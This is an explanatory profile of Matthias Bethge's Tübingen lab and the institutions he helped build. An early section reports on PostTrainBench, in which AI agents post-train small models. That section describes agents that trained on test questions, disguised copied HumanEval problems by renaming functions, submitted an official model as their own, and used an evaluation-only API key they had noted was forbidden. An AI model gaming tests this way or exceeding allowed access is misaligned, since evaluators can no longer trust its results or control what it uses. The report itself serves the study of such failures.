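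In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the programming ability of Gemma-3-4B, which solved none of the first 20 HumanEval problems. The agent downloaded training examples, wrote a filter to remove copies of the test problems, and started training on 203,178 examples. After almost six hours, the training hit a time limit at 38% complete. The agent cut the set to 20,000 examples and repaired a missing configuration file, and the model then scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's own model.

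The overall score is a weighted average. Each test's weight is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score),

where the official score belongs to the version that the model's developer post-trained. Official post-training adds 27.5 points on AIME and 83.5 on BFCL, so one point on AIME counts about three times as much.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the agents in the original results, with 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.6%) and GPT-5.2 (21.4%) were so close that repeating the runs could easily change the order. The base models reach 18.1% without any training if the prompt contains a few worked examples, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily in this way and to need more demanding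 methods after that. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. Only the Claude models added reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results from the trained model's own attempts.

Agents sometimes did better than the developers on single tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own version scored 67%. However, the agent had to prepare the model for just one use rather than the many Google had to cover.

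### Cheating and later scores

The audit of the newer agents produced 23 flags for training on test material. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and in one case added suffixes to the function names but left the logic and test cases unchanged. Kimi K2.5 broke a different rule by submitting the official version of Qwen3-1.7B after several failed attempts at training.

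GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an OpenAI access key, meant only for the evaluation, to generate training data, although it had correctly noted in its log more than four hours earlier that this was forbidden. Rank and colleagues suspect that the instruction had dropped out of the model's context, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. The same agent repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions, but these are stored online under the label "train", so it could have mistaken them for training data.

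Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues took this as a sign that more capable agents find more ways around the rules. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 1.6 points lower than Opus 4.6 and had no flags, so capability cannot be the whole explanation.

Scores rose quickly during 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same seven tests and four base models. It also reports 39.0% for a system of several cooperating agents that changes one part of the training procedure at a time. A newer version of the benchmark, 1.2, leaves out BFCL. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) list version 1.2 results for one base model, Qwen3-4B, with Claude Fable 5.1 first at 53.7%. The table's last column gives the share of the gap between the base model and the official version that the agent closed.

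| Results | Agent's model | Base | Agent | Official | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues, four base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |
| *TrainExplorer*, four base models | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5 | 36.2 | 51.1 | 66% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B only | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15.5 | 53.7 | 61.2 | 83% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because both the tests and the base models differ. In that row, Fable 5.1 did better than the official Qwen3-4B in writing, health advice and programming, but scored 25.3% on AIME against 53.3%. With the benchmark's weights, AIME accounts for 6.9 of the 7.6 points by which Fable 5.1 trailed overall.

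Other groups now train models to post-train other models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model on 324 successful sessions and raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0. Zheng and colleagues used a similar method to raise the score of GLM-5.3 from 36.6 to 48.2 on version 1.2 of the benchmark. Their training data overlapped with HumanEval, but that test accounts for only about half a point of the improvement. OpenAI has also used the benchmark, and according to Gao and colleagues, its report on GPT-5.6 introduced a shorter form with 12 combinations and a five-hour limit.

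### Agents that keep learning

In 2026 the Bethge Lab described its subject as continual self-improvement, or "agents that get better with use". Its home page shows this as a cycle of four steps: deploy, measure, remember and realign. Most language models stop learning when their developer releases them. An agent built on one can keep notes for later tasks, but the model itself stays the same. Retraining the model on new experience can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses abilities it learned earlier.

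The usual remedy is regularization, which penalizes changes to the parts of the network that earlier abilities depend on. On its earlier research page, the group argued that such methods do not scale. It hypothesized that people avoid the problem by learning in reusable parts, such as objects, that they can recombine in new situations. The group also called for benchmarks to go with this hypothesis.

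PostTrainBench covers only part of this aim, because each run has a fixed test and ends after ten hours. An agent that learns from daily use would have to work out for itself what to improve and keep its other abilities as it does. The cheating cases also show why the measuring step is difficult, because an agent that influences its own training could raise its score without getting better at the task.

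The group works closely on this research with Open Athena, a nonprofit that aims to bring frontier AI capabilities to universities, and publishes its benchmarks, code and data. Cost is a constraint in this kind of research. Rank and colleagues put the cost of one full evaluation at up to $840 for processors, plus about $910 in fees for the most expensive agent.

### Students and collaborators

Two of Bethge's early doctoral students are now professors in Tübingen. Jakob Macke worked with him at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics and in 2009 led a paper on generating artificial spike trains with chosen correlations. He holds the chair for Machine Learning in Science and develops methods for fitting scientific simulations to data. Philipp Berens was the second author of the 2010 *Science* study and led the 2011 paper on neurometric functions. In 2018 he was first author of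 a study comparing methods for estimating spikes from calcium imaging, in which cells light up when they are active. He directs the Hertie Institute for AI in Brain Health.

Alexander Ecker, who worked on both the *Science* study and style transfer, is now a professor in Göttingen. Leon Gatys, first author on the style transfer papers, wrote his doctoral thesis under Bethge and then joined Apple.

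Brendel came to Tübingen as a postdoc and later led his own team within the group. He now heads a research group on robust machine learning at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Geirhos finished his doctorate in 2022 with a thesis comparing human and machine decisions, then joined Google DeepMind, where he has continued to study machine vision. Ameya Prabhu joined the lab as a postdoc after a doctorate at Oxford. He was the third author of PostTrainBench, and in March 2026 he was still at the University of Tübingen and its AI Center.

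## Building research institutions in Tübingen and Europe

Many of Bethge's students and colleagues worked in institutions that he helped set up or run. The first was a neuroscience center that opened in 2010, followed by ELLIS, the Tübingen AI Center, a national school competition and a European alliance for startups.

### The Bernstein Center

The Bernstein Center for Computational Neuroscience Tübingen brings together experimenters who record from nerve cells and theorists who model what the cells compute. It belongs to a national network that had about 200 research groups at 20 locations in 2010. Bethge was the new center's coordinator, and the federal research ministry supported it with eight million euros, according to the University of Tübingen's *Sight and perception* (2010).

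Bethge's CV lists him as the center's coordinator from 2008, two years before it existed, probably because he was coordinating the application. The science news service idw dates the founding to 2010 "under the direction of" Bethge, so "coordinator" and "director" seem to be two names for the same job.

The center's first subject was perceptual inference, the way the brain combines sensory input with what it already knows. For example, someone who sees a rounded piece of grey plastic sticking out from under a newspaper immediately recognizes it as a mobile phone. Bethge said in 2010 that no computer algorithm came close to matching this ability.

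The federal money ran until 2017, according to BCCN Tübingen's *Neural Mechanisms of Perceptual Inference (BMBF funding 2010-2017)*, and was meant to create lasting structures connecting experimental neuroscience with machine learning. The center still exists. The Bernstein Network's *Bernstein Center for Computational Neuroscience Tübingen* cites Collaborative Research Center 1233, "Robust Vision", as a good example of that connection. The German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of basic research, renewed its support for the vision center around the end of 2020. Cyber Valley lists the renewal among its news about Bethge, which suggests that he was involved but does not show his role.

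### The argument for ELLIS

On April 24, 2018, machine learning researchers from Germany, France, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland called for a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) in an open letter (ELLIS, 2018). They argued that machine learning was driving a technological revolution and that Europe was not keeping up. North America had many of the best laboratories and doctoral programs, and North America and China were both investing far more than Europe.

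The signatories were most concerned about losing researchers. Companies had begun to do a large part of the basic research and offered scientists higher salaries and considerable freedom. Most of the leading companies were controlled by American or Chinese interests, and American ones were constantly trying to recruit the top researchers at Europe's few remaining centers. Each departure also left Europe with one fewer teacher of future researchers. The signatories thought Europe had too few positions that could attract outstanding scientists, though they saw "no shortage of funding for AI research" as such.

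Their model was the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which had sites in several countries and was jointly financed by 21 states. ELLIS would likewise have laboratories at the strongest existing sites. It would offer young researchers a path to a permanent position and let senior ones divide their time between ELLIS and a university or company. Visitors would get housing, childcare and international schools, because scientists with families find it hard to move without them. Researchers could also start companies based on their inventions. ELLIS would take a modest share and make no further claims as long as the company was founded in a partner country.

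Each laboratory was to get about 100 million euros for infrastructure and an annual budget that would grow to 30 million euros over ten years. The signatories wanted to start that same year because they considered existing funding procedures too slow.

The University of Tübingen's *Spitzenforscher fordern europäisches Institut für maschinelles Lernen* (2018) lists Bethge as the first press contact, and ELLIS now calls him a cofounder. It is unclear how much of the letter he wrote.

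### Network, unit and institute

ELLIS took a looser form than its founders had proposed. They set it up as a society on December 6, 2018, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in Montreal. In the announcement, Bethge said that Europe "has been an incredibly creative place in the past" and should also help shape the future (ELLIS, 2018). More than two years later, Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, complained at a press briefing with Bethge that ELLIS still had no direct official funding (Science Media Center Germany, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2021).

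The name ELLIS now covers a network, its local units and a few institutes. The network connects researchers across Europe through research programs and a joint doctoral program. Each unit is a group of researchers at one location, and its host institutions commit the funding. Bethge and Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, led the Tübingen unit when ELLIS inaugurated its first 30 units in September 2020.

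Those units had together committed about 300 million euros over five years, according to Cyber Valley's *ELLIS inaugurates 30 research units at leading institutions across Europe* (2020). That averages two million euros per unit per year, a fifteenth of the annual budget the letter had envisaged for a mature laboratory. A fifth of the money was for shared activities such as exchanges and workshops.

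The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a separate research institute, comes closer to the original plan. In January 2022 the Hector Foundation, a private charity, agreed to give it 100 million euros over ten years (idw, 2022). This equaled the amount requested in the letter for infrastructure alone. The state's premier, the donor Hans-Werner Hector, Schölkopf and the university's president gave the official go-ahead. Bethge was not among them, but two of his collaborators, Wieland Brendel and Maksym Andriushchenko, later led research at the institute.

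By November 2025 the network had 43 sites in 16 countries, according to ELLIS (2025). This growth does not show whether the network has achieved its main aim of keeping more scientists in Europe's public institutions. Some of Bethge's former students went to American-owned companies, and others took up professorships in Germany.

### The Tübingen AI Center

The Tübingen AI Center began in October 2018 as one of four competence centers for machine learning that the federal research ministry was setting up. Bethge coordinated it. The ministry provided about 6.6 million euros for the first four years, according to the Bernstein Network's *Competence Centers for Machine Learning in Tübingen and Berlin* (2018).

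The center's first task was to develop more robust learning systems that cope with unexpected changes and react in ways people can predict and understand. Bethge's own group was studying similar problems, and its paper on texture and shape appeared a few months later.

A project grant ends on a fixed date, which makes it hard to create professorships or offer people long careers. In November 2020 the federal government and five states agreed to turn the competence centers, by then five, into permanent institutions. The centers would share 100 million euros a year, half from the federal government and half from the states, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin center. Tübingen has received just under 20 million euros a year since July 1, 2022, according to the Baden-Württemberg Ministry of Science's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022). Its first grant had averaged 1.65 million a year, so its federal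 and state income rose about twelvefold.

At the formal inauguration on July 18, 2023, Bethge said the money would make it possible to double the founding team of professors, Max Planck directors and group leaders. He also called for "maximum agility" in research, teaching and putting results to use. The state's premier, Winfried Kretschmann, was more cautious about permanence, saying the two governments had committed ten million euros each "until at least 2028", according to Cyber Valley's *National Research Center for AI in Tübingen celebrates inception* (2023).

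Some of the money goes to small projects through an Agile Transfer Fund for socially useful ideas. One early recipient was Polybot, in which Brendel's team wanted to use swarms of small robots to automate farming that restores the soil. Another was "KI macht Schule", which develops teaching materials about AI.

Bethge led the center as director, with Schölkopf as co-director. Philipp Hennig has since joined them as a director. Hennig, who came to Tübingen in 2011, helped establish probabilistic numerics, which treats a numerical calculation as an estimate with its own uncertainty. In the Tübingen AI Center's announcement, Hennig said that AI plays "a central, but not always a positive role" in the most important challenges of the time, and that Europe was "on the backfoot".

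### Two startups and a school competition

In July 2026 the University of Tübingen announced that two companies linked to the center would each receive three million euros from SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation. They were among ten teams from across Europe to pass the first round of the agency's Next Frontier AI Challenge. The competition aims to produce three European AI companies worth billions within 24 months.

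Ontic Labs is building a model to train robots, which learns from videos and experience how physical objects behave. Feyer combines AI with physical simulation to design industrial hardware such as lasers and microscopes. The University of Tübingen does not list Bethge as a founder of either company. His connection to Ontic Labs is indirect, through its cofounder Brendel. Peter Gehler, who had worked with Bethge at Amazon and is now a professor at the center, helped both teams with their applications.

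Bethge helped initiate the Bundeswettbewerb Künstliche Intelligenz (BWKI), a national competition in which school students develop their own AI projects. The center launched it with the engineering company Bosch in 2018, and the Carl Zeiss Foundation later became an important funder. In 2022, Bethge said the competition should strengthen young people's self-confidence and encourage them to look for new solutions with new technologies, according to Cyber Valley's *BWKI honors teams of students*.

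Participants enter alone or in teams of up to four. The main prize is 1,500 euros and an internship at a technology company, and the most sustainable project wins a separate prize of 1,000 euros. The first competition attracted almost 1,500 participants.

The 2024 winner built a device that recognizes harmful mites on bees and sorts out the infected bees for treatment. According to the Tübingen AI Center's *Outstanding students at the Federal Competition for Artificial Intelligence*, the jury gave the 2025 main prize to a 17-year-old who tried to explain the behavior of language models by having them write texts backwards as well as forwards. Ten teams reached that year's final, which was the competition's seventh.

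### The ELIAS Alliance

The ELIAS Alliance tries to bring entrepreneurship into university research and teaching. It grew out of ELLIS, and the European Union funds it through the European Lighthouse of AI for Sustainability project. Bethge now heads the alliance, and ai@cam (2024), the University of Cambridge's AI program, calls him the alliance's "main initiator".

The alliance started on November 8, 2024, with local nodes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Cambridge, Copenhagen, Munich, Potsdam, Tübingen and Zurich. Each node is supposed to connect students and researchers with startups, investors and established companies in its region. Students should be able to earn their degrees through projects aimed at practical innovation. The alliance also planned a European program for master's projects, an accelerator for young companies and an open-source foundation model, a large general model that others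 can adapt.

Bethge described the idea behind it as knowledge and value creation being "two sides of the same coin". German universities have traditionally tended to keep the two further apart. He had already combined them in his own career, as DeepArt and Maddox AI both grew out of research in his group.

A year after the launch there were still eight nodes. At a summit in Copenhagen in November 2025, the alliance gave its first Sciencepreneurship Award to Max Welling, a machine learning professor in Amsterdam and cofounder of the materials company CuspAI. The award was for work Welling had already done, so it is not evidence that the alliance produces companies. At the summit, Bethge and other researchers also met European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Ekaterina Zaharieva. They discussed the need for faster, larger and better coordinated innovation funding, according to ELLIS (2025).

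### Bethge's case for European AI

Bethge explained his views on research policy most fully at the German-language press briefing of March 17, 2021. He summed them up with an old advertising slogan, "Vorsprung durch Technik", or "advantage through technology". He argued that to be competitive, a country first needs a technological lead, which requires attracting creative people who develop new ideas. Only then does it need an environment that turns those ideas into products.

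He cited the American company OpenAI and the British company DeepMind as examples. Young scientists dreamed of working there, he said, because both had reinvented how research is done. They combined curiosity-driven work with practical problem solving, and their researchers sat close to programmers and engineers. University groups of the usual size could not easily do the same. OpenAI had been founded only in the previous decade, and Germany still had nothing comparable. "We have to get something like that on the road," he said.

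The moderator asked whether public money should go into European versions of the giant language models or into more daring goals. Bethge chose neither and said politicians would find it difficult to decide in advance which technical problems researchers should solve, since judging what is possible at a given time takes expertise. In his view, governments should instead bring in the best people, remove bureaucratic obstacles and make it easier to apply results. He opposed the "watering can", a German expression for spreading money thinly over everyone.

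After the four men on the podium were asked about the lack of women in the field, Bethge proposed a test of a good research site: whether top women and top scientists from abroad want to work there. He said less about open research, although the institutions he helped found have committed to it. The ELLIS letter required that joint research with industry be openly publishable when it involved public money.

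### Objections

Other AI researchers objected that ELLIS was too narrow. In June 2018 a second group, CLAIRE (now CAIRNE), published its own letter calling for investment in all areas of AI, not only machine learning. The ELLIS signatories replied that learning was driving recent progress and was "our best chance to approach human-level general intelligence". The two groups agreed to endorse each other's proposals. Later developments have favored the ELLIS side on the technical question, since the strongest AI systems are all based on machine learning.

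Concentrating money on a few excellent places may weaken the rest. Krüger, who supported both initiatives, warned at the briefing that broad university education was one of the reasons for Germany's strong position in AI. But he also opposed spreading money evenly across institutions. His compromise was a small group of top institutions alongside secure funding for basic research at ordinary universities. Bethge emphasized the top institutions.

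The moderator also raised the objection that Europe should not join a race for ever larger models, because they use so much energy and are hard to control. Kristian Kersting, a machine learning professor in Darmstadt, answered that Europeans could change such models only if they could build them. Otherwise German companies would buy access from Microsoft, as some already did. This is a good argument for having the expertise, but it does not show that European laboratories would build safer models once they were competing with American ones.

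The founders' relations with large companies are the weakest point in the case for ELLIS. In their letter of April 2018, they promised basic research "independent of industry interests" and described American recruitment as a threat. By December, Amazon, Facebook and Google were among the society's supporters. The founders had partly addressed this conflict in the letter, arguing that company laboratories make a location more attractive to students and train people who later found startups, and that clear rules on inventions can protect the public's share.

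According to Science Media Center Germany's transcript of the briefing, a journalist asked whether there was any realistic alternative to being paid by Big Tech, mentioning Amazon and Cyber Valley, in which Amazon is a partner. Krüger said he would not distinguish much between large and small companies, and that what mattered was a good exchange between research and industry. Bethge, who had worked for Amazon himself, talked about what universities could learn from DeepMind and OpenAI. Neither explained how a researcher who depends on a company's money stays independent of it.

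### Risk and regulation

At the briefing, Bethge acknowledged that many people fear AI and connected this fear with the history of industry. Since the industrial revolution, he said, people had increasingly adapted to machines. Assembly lines made work uniform, and large farm machines did the same to the land, because the technology was too inflexible to deal with variety. He hoped that with machine learning, machines would adapt to the needs of people and nature "and not the other way round".

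When someone asked for an example, he admitted that this was still "more a dream than reality". He mentioned a postdoc, about to become a professor, who wanted to build robots that could tend fields with many different crops. This was probably Brendel, whose Polybot project the AI Center later funded. Such robots need reliable vision and a model of their surroundings, and Bethge expected a lot of progress on both within five years.

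His complaint about bureaucracy concerned how research is funded and organized, and he did not discuss laws on AI products. When the moderator asked about military uses, Kersting and Krüger answered, but Bethge did not. He also does not appear to have taken a public position on extreme risks from AI, such as human extinction, or on pausing its development. His papers on shortcut learning and on agents that cheat are about ways AI systems fail, but they do not include his opinion on either question.
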